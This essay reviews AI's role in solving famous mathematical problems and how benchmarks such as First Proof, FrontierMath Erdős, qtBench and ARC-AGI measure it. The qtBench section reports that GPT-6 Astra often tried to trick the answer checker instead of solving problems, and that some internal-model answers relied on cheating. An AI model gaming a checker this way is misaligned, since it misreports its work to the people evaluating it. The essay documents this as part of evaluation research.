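Some of the failures are public. OpenAI's model Astra had not solved any of the Millennium problems when the company introduced it in August, The Decoder reports. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that it had asked an internal version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it raised a lower bound in a related question about the zeros from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. Anthropic described this as an unintended by-product of the request and didn't expect the techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis. The problem was no closer to a solution than it had been a week before, according to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, but Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis about three months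 later.

The number of attempts on a famous problem is hard to interpret because companies are likely to try the same few problems with each new model. A success may therefore follow several failures by weaker models. Counting those failures would understate what the latest model can do, but leaving them out would make it look as if the first serious attempt had worked.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, argued that the Riemann proof answers the worry that AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. That worry was reasonable for the earlier results, he argued, but the Riemann hypothesis was the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his argument.

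Yudkowsky is right that nobody chose this target after seeing the result. Forecasts also suggest that few people thought the problem was easy. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date of a solution was in the 2040s in July and 2035 a week before the announcement. Mowshowitz notes that many forecasters don't keep their numbers up to date, so they probably expected a solution somewhat earlier than that, but still well after 2026.

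But we can't infer the success rate from one problem, even if it was named in advance. One proof of the Riemann hypothesis is enough to refute the claim that AI can help only with problems that people neglected, regardless of how many other problems the companies tried. However, we need to know about the failures to predict whether a model will solve the next famous problem. The remaining Millennium problems may be much harder for AI, or the companies may have spent less on them.

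### Who did what in the Riemann proof

Alpöge described the division of labour in a four-page note he released with the proof. The starting point was a known argument by Sergei Stepanov for an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers.

Stepanov's argument bounds the number of solutions of an equation by constructing a polynomial that is zero many times over at every solution. For example, (*x* − 2)³ is zero three times over at 2, so it has multiplicity 3 there. A polynomial of degree *D* can have at most *D* zeros, counted with multiplicity. If it has multiplicity *m* at each of *N* solutions, then *Nm* is at most *D*, so *N* is at most *D*/*m*. A higher multiplicity therefore gives a better bound.

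Mathematicians find the multiplicity of a zero by taking derivatives, but a whole number has no obvious derivative. Alpöge says he had the two of them work on combining two different ideas in a simplified "toy" setting, and then guided them to the right setting for the real problem. The ideas led them to consider theta lifts, which carry a function from one system of symmetries to another. A chain of theta lifts might imitate multiplicity, with each lift acting as one more repetition of a zero.

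Claude suggested a chain of about √*X* lifts for primes up to *X*, or about a thousand lifts for primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this line alone to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". He says there were tens of such moments, and that Claude "far outpaced" him "near the finish line".

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but stressed that Alpöge, an exceptionally talented mathematician, had guided the process extensively. Many people on social media thought that AI alone had solved the problem, but Marcus concluded that current AI could not have done so.

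The note supports Marcus on the guidance, since an amateur could not have chosen the toy setting or recognised its counterpart in the full problem. The conclusion that AI could not have done it alone is less certain, because nobody has reported giving the same model only the problem in November and letting it work alone. Marcus also wrote that he had heard of no new techniques, which is hard to reconcile with the chain of theta lifts. He described the collaboration as lasting months, but Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November, less than six weeks.

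Alpöge is the only witness to most of this, and he works for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. He released the proof a day after the company's stock-market debut. According to Maier, his note addresses the timing and rejects the cynical interpretation. Anthropic gains if Claude gets the credit, but a mathematician ordinarily has strong reasons to claim credit for himself, so it is unclear whether his account would err towards giving Claude too much credit or too little.

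Alpöge's record makes it more important to know how much expert guidance the models needed. He also worked on the Jacobian counterexample, the missing Hadamard matrices, the six-dimensional sphere and the Navier–Stokes equations without a force. If the models needed little guidance, we might expect a wider range of people to have produced famous solutions. But Alpöge also had unusual access to the models. Tao (2026) notes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the Riemann proof came from an internal model, which outside mathematicians could not use. The public record doesn't show how much was due to his skill and how much to the model.

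Alpöge's Jacobian result is easier to interpret because he used Claude Fable 5, a model available to the public. Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, had suggested the problem, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. The human contribution seems to have been smaller here, though choosing a problem that has a short counterexample was an important part of it.

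### Navier–Stokes and the people behind it

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes the 10,000 agents as autonomous but under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. OpenAI confirms in its own account that people moved agents between problems and passed on promising ideas.

Buckmaster described more human involvement. He said that in a call two days before the announcement, OpenAI at first told him the model had simply been given the problem statement. During the call he learned that a team had worked on the problem, tried several approaches, and started the model on easier problems. People had also used another AI tool to help write the prompt that OpenAI showed him.

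Buckmaster and Alpöge had been working on the version with a force for most of the past year. Buckmaster found it suspicious that OpenAI took the same unusual route within days, after news of their progress had spread, though he said he was accusing nobody. OpenAI says the rumour about two Millennium problems prompted its search. Even a vague rumour can help, because a company learns from it that a problem is within reach and worth a large budget.

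Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa devised the basic strategy for the version with a force, and Buckmaster thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal for it. Tao (2026) explains the strategy in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term*. It starts with a smooth flow and the force that produces it, then adds a much finer ripple, shaped so that it almost obeys the equations as the existing flow carries it along. The force then needs only a tiny correction. The strategy repeats this step with ever finer ripples at ever shorter intervals. In the limit the flow breaks down, but the corrections are small enough for the force to stay smooth.

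Alpöge and Buckmaster used a variant of this method, with extensive help from language models, to prove a breakdown for three simpler sets of equations. They released those results the day before OpenAI's announcement. Tao wrote at the time that the variant would very likely extend to Navier–Stokes. So the last step was shorter than the problem's age of about 90 years suggests.

OpenAI's search was also expensive. TechSpot puts the computing cost at millions of dollars. This fits OpenAI's figure of about 300 billion tokens for the whole search, which would cost $3 million at an assumed $10 per million tokens. There is no figure for the Riemann hypothesis. *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026), a post on the blog Grey Enlightenment, complains that Alpöge did not say how much of Anthropic's computing power he used. The claim in its title is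 a guess, but a reasonable one given the size of the proof.

A customer who reads that "AI" solved Navier–Stokes can't buy anything close to that effort with an ordinary subscription. The theorem is still true however large the budget was, and a few million dollars is cheap for solving a problem that had occupied specialists for generations.

### A proof that nobody can explain yet

Alpöge published the Riemann proof as about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with no explanatory comments. According to Maier, the files contain around 819,000 theorems and lemmas. Lean's shared mathematics library, Mathlib, has just over two million lines.

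Mathematicians can nevertheless be confident that the theorem is true. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes what volunteers checked in the first day. The statement of the hypothesis came from Mathlib, where experts had already examined it. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the files was exactly Mathlib's version of the hypothesis. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

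Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology kept a public record of such checks. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that all 8,322 Mathlib files it uses are identical to the official ones. These checks rule out the simplest ways to cheat, such as assuming the conclusion as an axiom or changing a definition. One of the independent checkers took less than 28 minutes to check the full proof.

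No person could read it nearly that fast. Alpöge had Claude draft a version in ordinary language, which ran to more than 250,000 pages, and TechSpot quotes him as calling it an "unreadable travesty". Reading it at 20 pages a day would take about 34 years. Alpöge admits that he has not mastered large parts of the argument, and Maier writes that nobody can explain it from beginning to end.

A result can be useful even without an explanation of why it is true. All the theorems that assumed the Riemann hypothesis now hold without that assumption. Volunteers also combined the new proof with an existing Lean file to prove Robin's inequality, a statement about the divisors of whole numbers. This required knowing only that the hypothesis is true.

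Understanding a proof means knowing which ideas make it work and where else they might apply. Nine mathematicians explained the unit distance proof, and within a week others had used its technique on a new problem. The Jacobian counterexample was even simpler, since anyone with suitable software can check that the map has the required property and sends different points to the same place. Mathematicians cannot yet reuse the ideas in the Riemann proof, except for the few that Alpöge described in his note.

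Tao regards solving such problems as "only a proxy goal" for understanding. Shortly before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao (2026) warned on Mastodon that an AI-generated solution could hold the field back. The problem matters little for weather forecasts or engineering, where people already know how well their simulations work. Its value was in the new methods that attempts to solve it would produce. If a machine supplies an answer that teaches nobody anything, mathematicians lose a reason to develop those methods.

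On the day of the November announcements, Tao ranked them by how far people had "digested" them. A proof that the Euler equations can break down without a force came first, because it was written for human readers. The corresponding Navier–Stokes proof was readable in principle and followed an expected plan, in which a computer finds an approximate solution that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, and a rigorous argument then shows that an exact solution lies nearby. The Riemann proof came last.

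Computers have produced proofs before that nobody could check by hand. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map, which started a long debate about whether the result counted as a proof. But people had designed the strategy for that proof, reducing the problem to a finite list of cases and leaving only the cases to the machine. People have not yet worked out the strategy of the Riemann proof, although its checking is beyond serious doubt.

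The 250,000-page Riemann proof may well become much shorter. Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument massively, and plans to write a proper paper. His earlier work with Buckmaster suggests that this is realistic. On 15 August they obtained their results on the Euler equations and a related system, in a draft they called "the worst writeup we had ever seen in the history of mathematics", and a week later they confirmed the results in Lean. By 7 September they had at least one introduction in good shape, and Tao could summarise the main ideas after a half-hour phone call with Buckmaster. Simplifying the Riemann proof will probably take much more time, because it is far longer and, on a first look, draws on much more of modern number theory. A version of a few hundred pages built around one new idea would be strong evidence that the collaboration produced real insight, but if most of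 the original pages turn out to be necessary, the proof will be better evidence of what enormous amounts of computing can do.

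## Controlled tests on open problems

A company that announces a proof has usually chosen the problem, the budget and the amount of human help itself. Independent testers can decide in advance on a list of problems, the same limits on time or money for every system, and no human help once a run has started. They report failures as well as successes, so outsiders can calculate a success rate. Tao has listed what company announcements leave out, and Adamczewski and Bloom add that companies seldom run different models on the same problems, so nobody can tell which model was the first capable of finding a given proof.

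### First Proof

In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues released the ten lemmas in *First Proof* (2026) and kept the proofs encrypted while others looked for their own. Each lemma had a proof of five pages or less, so no system could fail because a problem was impossible.

The organisers controlled little else. Anyone could enter, with any amount of help, and nobody graded the answers formally. OpenAI used a model that was still in training, which solved two problems at first and more as training went on, according to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, and for some problems they picked the best of a few attempts. OpenAI first thought that six of the ten proofs were probably right, but it stopped counting one after reading the official commentary, leaving five. It admitted that the "fast sprint" was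 not a properly controlled evaluation. Because the model kept changing and staff helped it, the five solutions can't serve as a score for any one model.

The organisers ran the tests for the second batch themselves, using a procedure described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026). Contributors needed a complete proof of at most eight pages that had never appeared online, and they promised not to work for AI companies from March to September. The organisers had several public models try the candidate problems for up to 30 minutes each, under an arrangement that kept the companies from storing the questions. They dropped two problems whose answers followed quickly from published results, and the models solved none of the remaining ten. This filter probably made the set a little harder for AI than ordinary lemmas of the same length.

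The four systems tested were ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt and harnesses from three academic teams. All had to use publicly available models. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that the organisers turned down offers to test more advanced internal models. Each system received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to answer without further human input. Computing was unlimited, but First Proof published the costs.

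A technical failure lost one answer, leaving 39 submissions for 30 expert referees. At least two referees read each proof, and the proofs were labeled with animal names such as Ocelot and Badger. A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. A proof with an error failed unless the referees would trust a competent mathematician to fix it without another review.

Four systems together produced passing answers to seven of the ten problems. Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, gives the best single system's score as six. First Proof (2026) later published figures that imply a score of seven for ProofCouncil, a harness from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, and five for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. ProofCouncil's run cost about $3,200 and ChatGPT's cost $117.

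The time a problem had taken people was a poor guide to whether the systems could solve it. Larry Guth's lemma in metric geometry had taken him about two weeks, at a third of his working time, and no system made substantial progress on it. A question about a randomly disturbed heat equation had taken its contributors four to five weeks, but one system solved it with a new approach that impressed the referees.

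Another problem came from the geometry of Möbius bands, the loops you get by joining the ends of a paper strip with a half twist. Richard Schwartz had proved that the strip must be more than √3 (about 1.73) times as long as it is wide. For First Proof he restated the question for bands made of triangles that stretch and shrink in certain ways, so that a model could not just quote the published theorem. Three systems solved it, all by translating Schwartz's earlier proof. Several solutions reused his wording, sometimes line by line, without citing the paper. They still passed because the organisers had decided not to fail a correct and comprehensible proof for bad citations. Schwartz had predicted that a good graduate student who knew the earlier proof could solve the new problem fairly quickly, while someone who didn't know it might need years. Success on this problem is therefore evidence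 that a model can adapt a known argument, which is useful in research, but not that it could have found the original one.

In October 2026, First Proof tested five systems on ten new problems, whose proofs could now be up to twelve pages long. Jiang and colleagues explain that referees could give an incorrect proof a negative score, while a blank answer or an acknowledged partial result got zero for correctness. The rule discourages convincing but wrong proofs, which waste experts' time.

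ProofCouncil, a harness that uses GPT-6 Astra and other models, solved nine of the ten problems for $1,888. Astra by itself solved seven for $36, so the harness cost about 52 times as much for two more solutions. Every problem was solved by at least one system. Citation of earlier work had improved since June but was still weak. Only four of Astra's ten answers cited it adequately.

The fifth system in First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) was Humanize, a harness that runs on Kimi K3, a model anyone can download. Its run cost about $2,000, and all its submissions had major errors. Kimi K3 had scored at least 35 out of 42 on that summer's Olympiad paper. The harness may have caused some of the errors, but the difference between the two results supports Liu's distinction between contests and research.

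First Proof, like Epoch AI, takes money from the companies whose models it tests. OpenAI and Anthropic have made unrestricted donations to it. But neither company owned the problems or saw the answers in advance, as OpenAI did with most of FrontierMath. First Proof also publishes the proofs, costs and referee reports after each round.

### Little-studied conjectures in OEIS Open

Expert referees are expensive, and First Proof has to assemble them again for every new system. If a test requires proofs in Lean, a computer can grade them, so testers can use hundreds of problems.

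The 492 conjectures in OEIS Open come from an earlier project. Its team collected 2,649 conjectures from the encyclopedia of integer sequences and used Google's model Gemini to select 500 that were interesting, suited to automated proof and not famous. A second Gemini-based system translated these into Lean, and eight dropped out for technical reasons. Adamczewski gave each model one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture, with up to $50 and 72 hours per attempt. The models had no internet access, and a separate computer environment checked their final files so that they could not pass by tampering with the checker.

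Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 of the 492 conjectures, or 30%. GPT-5.5 resolved 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%. On a random subset of 100, with $200 for each, the models scored between 29% and 44%.

Opus spent an average of $10 on each conjecture that it resolved. Like OpenAI's figure of $2,000 for its ten results in August, this leaves out the failures. If each of the 345 failed attempts used its full $50 budget, the failures cost about $17,000 and the successes about $1,500. That comes to roughly $127 per resolved conjecture, which is still cheap but nearly thirteen times the $10 average.

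The success rate rose by about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending. If that trend continued, a model that resolved 44% of conjectures at $200 each would need about $20,000 each to resolve 64%.

More elaborate harnesses, however, made no difference to the score. Google's AlphaProof Nexus, which evolves a population of partial proofs, had resolved 44 of the same conjectures, while Opus resolved more than three times as many with a few simple tools. Newer models account for part of that gap. ProofCouncil did gain from its harness in First Proof, perhaps because it had to find errors in ordinary prose, whereas Lean automatically flags errors in a model's proofs.

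The scores may be slightly too high, because a conjecture mistranslated into Lean tends to be easier to settle than the real one. Adamczewski did not recheck the Lean statements against the original conjectures and expects that some are wrong.

### Sixty-eight conjectures that mathematicians care about

For FrontierMath Erdős, Thomas Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026. He wanted the most interesting and difficult ones, and a human solution to any of them had to deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Bloom calls the choice "a very personal and subjective judgement", and seven of the 68 concern Sidon sets, a favourite topic of his. He also reviewed the Lean statements that had no existing version in a public library.

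Five models each got one attempt at every conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 resolved none. These scores date from September 2026.

Some of Astra's attempts went over budget because OpenAI had not yet published its prices, and the testing software used those of an older model, which were about half as high. Astra's failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this by counting only the solutions that Astra had found for $300 or less at its true prices, which excluded a third solution that had cost $405.

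Two out of 68 is 2.9%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 0.4% to 10.2%. For the models that solved none, the interval is 0% to 5.3%. These intervals overlap, so the difference could be due to luck and would not by itself prove that Astra was better. The calculation also treats the conjectures as independent draws from a larger pool, but Bloom picked them by hand.

Adamczewski and Bloom reran Astra on most of the problems, often with a larger budget, and it eventually resolved five. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or more than $44,000 per resolved conjecture.

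| Problem | Result | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 |
| 56 others | Unresolved | 0 of 172 |

These results help show whether a low success rate means a small chance on every problem or a good chance on a few, which OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts left unclear. If Astra had a 3% chance on every problem, the probability of solving a given one in all six attempts would be less than one in a billion, and the probability of failing 172 times in a row would be only about 0.5%. So Astra can solve a few of these problems almost every time and most of them hardly ever. Extra attempts helped on the three in between.

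The best-known solutions fall outside the 3%. Problem 1 is about sets of numbers in which no two different groups have the same sum. The powers of two 1, 2, 4 and 8 have this property. So do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is 7 rather than 8. Erdős, who dated the problem to 1931, conjectured that the largest of *n* such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^*n*. Astra disproved this, but that was the $405 solution. Problem 548 is the Erdős–Sós conjecture from 1962, that a network with enough connections must contain every tree of a given size. Astra's proof, which Bloom calls "surprisingly short and elegant", came from one of the extra attempts.

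The date of the selection also lowered the score. Bloom could choose only from problems still open in August, after AI systems had solved the unit distance problem and at least two other famous ones. A list of the most interesting Erdős problems made at the start of the year would probably have included some of these, and the same model would have done better on it.

Requiring Lean may lower the score too. A model can find a correct argument but reach its spending limit before writing every step formally. If the argument uses a standard theorem that is missing from Lean's library, the model must first prove that theorem. There is no partial credit, even for proving that a conjecture would settle a more famous problem, a result mathematicians would value highly. *OpenProblemBench* (2026), a set of 82 open problems in mathematics and theoretical physics, has a procedure for judging partial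 progress, but it is harder to apply consistently than a Lean check.

### Answers that a program can check

A program can check some answers to open problems, as with the Jacobian counterexample, so testers need neither referees nor formal proofs for them. Two earlier benchmarks use only problems of this kind. Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems has 50 questions from working mathematicians, each with its own checking program. HorizonMath has 101 problems, in which the model must find an exact formula, improve a known bound or construct an object that may not exist.

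Adamczewski and Bloom point out several weaknesses in this design. Most open problems call for a proof of a general statement, so they don't fit the format. A wrong answer can also pass. For example, a formula for a constant might match every digit the program compares but differ in later ones. HorizonMath describes accepted formulas as "best regarded as conjectures until proven". The checking programs can also be faulty, and in July 2026 Epoch AI removed two problems because their programs could not reliably recognise a correct solution.

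Some of the problems may also have no answer of the required kind. A model can't get credit for proving that no such answer exists, though it could in Lean. Epoch AI estimates that 10% to 40% of its open problems are unsolvable for this reason, which would put the best possible score on the 50 somewhere between 30 and 45.

A program can accept a bad answer even when it checks everything it was meant to check. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (Cainelli, Iraci and colleagues, 2026) presents qtBench, a set of 29 open problems in which the model must find a natural rule behind a list of numbers. In the paper's solved example, five paths cross a 3-by-3 grid from corner to corner without dipping below the diagonal. The known counts require one path to have the value 0, two the value 1, one the value 2 and one the value 3. A good rule that gives these counts is to count the whole squares between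 the path and the diagonal. Putting the five paths in any order and assigning them the values 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3 also gives the right counts, but it is a cheat because it explains nothing.

Cainelli and colleagues therefore had a language model inspect any answer that passed the program, and they recommend that an expert read any that pass both checks. In a trial on 102 made-up answers, half of them cheats, the language model classified every one correctly.

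GPT-6 Astra had two hours for each of the 29 problems and solved none. In the logs, it often gave up on a problem that seemed too hard and tried to trick the checker instead. OpenAI then offered answers from its internal models to 21 problems. Cainelli and colleagues considered ten of these genuine and found that at least four others relied on cheating. Counting every proposed answer would give the internal models a score of 72%, instead of 34% for the genuine ones. The results also don't measure how much better the internal models are than Astra, because OpenAI ran them in its own harness and outsiders can't repeat the runs.

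### How much the choice of problems matters

GPT-6 Astra's scores on four tests range from almost perfect to zero. The first comes from OpenAI's announcement of the model, *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Test | Problems | Score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard questions with known answers | 98% |
| First Proof, third batch | Ten unpublished results | 70% |
| FrontierMath Erdős | 68 hand-picked open conjectures | 3% |
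| qtBench | 29 open problems in combinatorics | 0% |

The model's versions and settings varied, but higher spending did not mean a higher score. Astra's cost per problem was less than $4 on First Proof and up to $300 on the Erdős conjectures.

Two of the tests can be compared more closely because both use open conjectures and Lean. Claude Fable 5 scored 44% on the OEIS Open subset but resolved none of Bloom's 68 conjectures, despite having a larger budget for them. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 43% and 0%. Chance can't explain differences of this size, since the 95% interval for 44 out of 100 is 34% to 54%. Anthropic could accurately have announced that its model resolves nearly half of a sample of open conjectures, even though it resolved none in the other sample. The main difference between the tests is that Gemini had been told to leave famous problems out of OEIS Open, while Bloom looked for important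 ones.

Testers can reduce the influence of taste by choosing problems at random. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) samples randomly from a large collection of conjectures in mathematicians' papers. Random sampling makes the score representative of the collection, but somebody still decides what goes into it. A collection of everything mathematicians have called a conjecture will contain many questions that nobody has tried hard to answer.

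Another approach is to attempt every problem from one source. *Bolzano* (2026) describes a system for solving open problems. Its team used AI agents to extract 420 open problems from papers at STOC 2026, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. The system, running on GPT-5.5, spent the same limited effort on each problem and produced 41 promising results (about 10%). The team reported only four problems as solved (about 1%), because it had checked those results carefully and the original papers' authors had confirmed them. The true rate may be higher, but someone would have to check the other 37 results to establish it.

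### Fresh problems and finding good questions

Controlled tests become less useful as models solve the problems. Bloom has posted explanations of Astra's five solutions online, so testers will have to compare later models on the other 63. Each time models solve more problems, the remaining set will get harder, and a larger share of it will be problems that AI has already failed to solve.

First Proof avoids this by using new problems in every batch, but a higher score could then reflect either better models or easier problems. ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems in October than in June, but Jiang and colleagues advise against combining the two batches into one success rate, because both the problems and the scoring rules had changed. The surest way to measure progress would be to run the older models on the October problems.

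All these tests begin after a person has chosen the question. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding good conjectures and definitions at least as important as proving theorems, but say they have no concrete proposal for measuring whether AI can do it. This limitation is greatest in First Proof, whose contributors had already picked a short, provable statement from a larger project. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that finding the statement of a crucial lemma is often much harder than proving it.

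The problems in qtBench come somewhat closer to this part of research. The model has to propose a rule that nobody has written down, but it doesn't have to prove that the rule always works. A natural rule that fits all the available data counts as a conjecture, which specialists regard as a substantial contribution. However, people had already decided which numbers were worth explaining.

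## Puzzle tests: ARC-AGI and the Tower of Hanoi dispute

A model that attempts an open conjecture has already learned from a great deal of mathematics. ARC-AGI (AGI stands for "artificial general intelligence") is designed to remove that advantage, so that scores reflect how well a system copes with something new.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill at a task is a poor guide to intelligence, because developers can achieve any level of skill by supplying enough built-in knowledge or training data, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Suppose two people start with the same knowledge and reach the same level at chess, one after a hundred games and the other after ten thousand. By this definition, the faster learner is more intelligent,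 at least at chess.

The formal definition combines four quantities: the range of tasks, how far they go beyond what the system has met before, the knowledge it starts with (its "priors"), and the experience it gets. Roughly, a system's score is its skill at unfamiliar tasks divided by the priors and experience it needed. Chollet expresses these quantities in algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest program that can produce it. No general method exists for computing that length, so a practical test can only approximate the definition.

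*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, expresses doubt that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence.

### A small grid puzzle

ARC puzzles limit both priors and experience. Solvers need only very basic ideas, such as that objects hold together, and see only a few examples of each rule. In the invented puzzle below, each grid is a single row of six squares. Letters stand for colours, and a dot stands for a black square.

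| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | `R . B B . .` | `. . B B . .` |
| Example 2 | `R R R . B B` | `R R R . . .` |
| Test | `G G . Y Y Y` | ? |

Several rules fit Example 1. The block that disappears could be the red one, the one on the left, any one-square block, or the smaller one. In Example 2, the red block on the left stays and a two-square block disappears. Only "the smaller block disappears" fits both examples, so the answer is `. . . Y Y Y`. Green and yellow appear in neither example, so the solver has to think about sizes rather than colours.

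The real grids have up to 30 by 30 squares and ten colours. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from the original set, now called ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has the same format, but its puzzles combine several rules or steps and take people about 300 seconds. The foundation, which Chollet started with Mike Knoop, keeps some puzzles private for official scores.

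A solver can reach a correct answer without having learned the rule. *PotARCin* (2026) examines whether a model that has inferred a rule can also use it in closely related cases.

### Games without instructions

In ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, the solver plays small video games. It sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours. On each turn it can press one of a few keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nothing moves between turns, so reflexes don't matter. Nobody tells the solver what the keys do or how to win. One game, tu93, is a kind of maze with guards and moving patrols. The solver must press keys to find out what moves, work out how the guards behave, and guess what ends the level. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine the rules the solver has learned.

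The score depends on the number of actions. If people who complete a level typically need *h* actions and the AI needs *a*, the AI gets (*h*/*a*)² for that level, up to a cap. An AI that takes twice as many actions as a person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15, so an AI that completes only the first three, as efficiently as people do, gets 40% for the game.

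This formula gives very low scores for inefficient play. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. A model that completed only the first level of every five-level game, just within that limit, would score 1/25 of 1/15, or about 0.3%. The models that scored below 1% in March 2026 may therefore still have completed some levels.

The human score of 100% means that people as a group can solve all the games, though most individuals can't. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game if at least two of them completed it. OpenAI later estimated from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. On ARC-AGI-2 the average tester scored about 60%.

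### Scores from 2020 to 2026

Scores on ARC-AGI-1 took four years to rise from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o, according to Chollet (quoted in Willison, 2024). Then a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which had trained on the public puzzles, scored 75.7%. The May 2025 result for ARC-AGI-2 comes from Chollet and colleagues' paper describing that test. ARC Prize's *Results* lists the most recent scores, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the lower November figure for GPT-6.2 Astra.

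| Date | Test | System and conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | Contest winner, brute-force search | about 20% |
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | o3 preview, $10,000 limit | 75.7% |
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | o3 preview, 172 times the computing | 87.5% |
| May 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | o3 | 3% |
| December 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| November 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
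| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 4.6, standard harness | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard harness | 7.8% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, adapted harness | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra, standard harness | 70.3% |
| November 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra, adapted harness | 100% |

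The models improved enormously, but it is less clear how much of their improvement on the grid puzzles was efficient learning in Chollet's sense. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check its own solutions and train on the successful reasoning. The private puzzles may then closely resemble ones the model has trained on, even if it has never seen any of them.

The foundation believes that this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not the companies intended it. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the instructions did not mention ARC or explain which number stood for which colour, but the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches ARC's colour code. This is good evidence that Gemini was trained on ARC puzzles, though the public ones would have been enough to teach it the code. The evidence doesn't show how much that training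 raised the score.

Much simpler programs can also do fairly well. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small model, trained from scratch in an hour and a half, that does only these puzzles. It scored 44% on the public version of ARC-AGI-1, but only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Nobody would call this program generally intelligent, so its ARC-AGI-1 score supports an objection in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) that the test risks measuring aptitude for one class of puzzle.

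ARC-AGI-3 is harder to prepare for. Only 25 games are public, and the foundation made the private ones more difficult and deliberately different. But companies had more than five months between the test's launch and GPT-6 Astra's score, and outsiders can't inspect the companies' training data for games that imitate the test's.

### What the harness changes

The 30-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores comes from the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains how the standard harness held back an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and brief notes but had to work out the game again on each turn. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. One screen has 4,096 squares, so the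 history could hold at most about 42 screens, but a late level of one public game takes people about 50 actions.

OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

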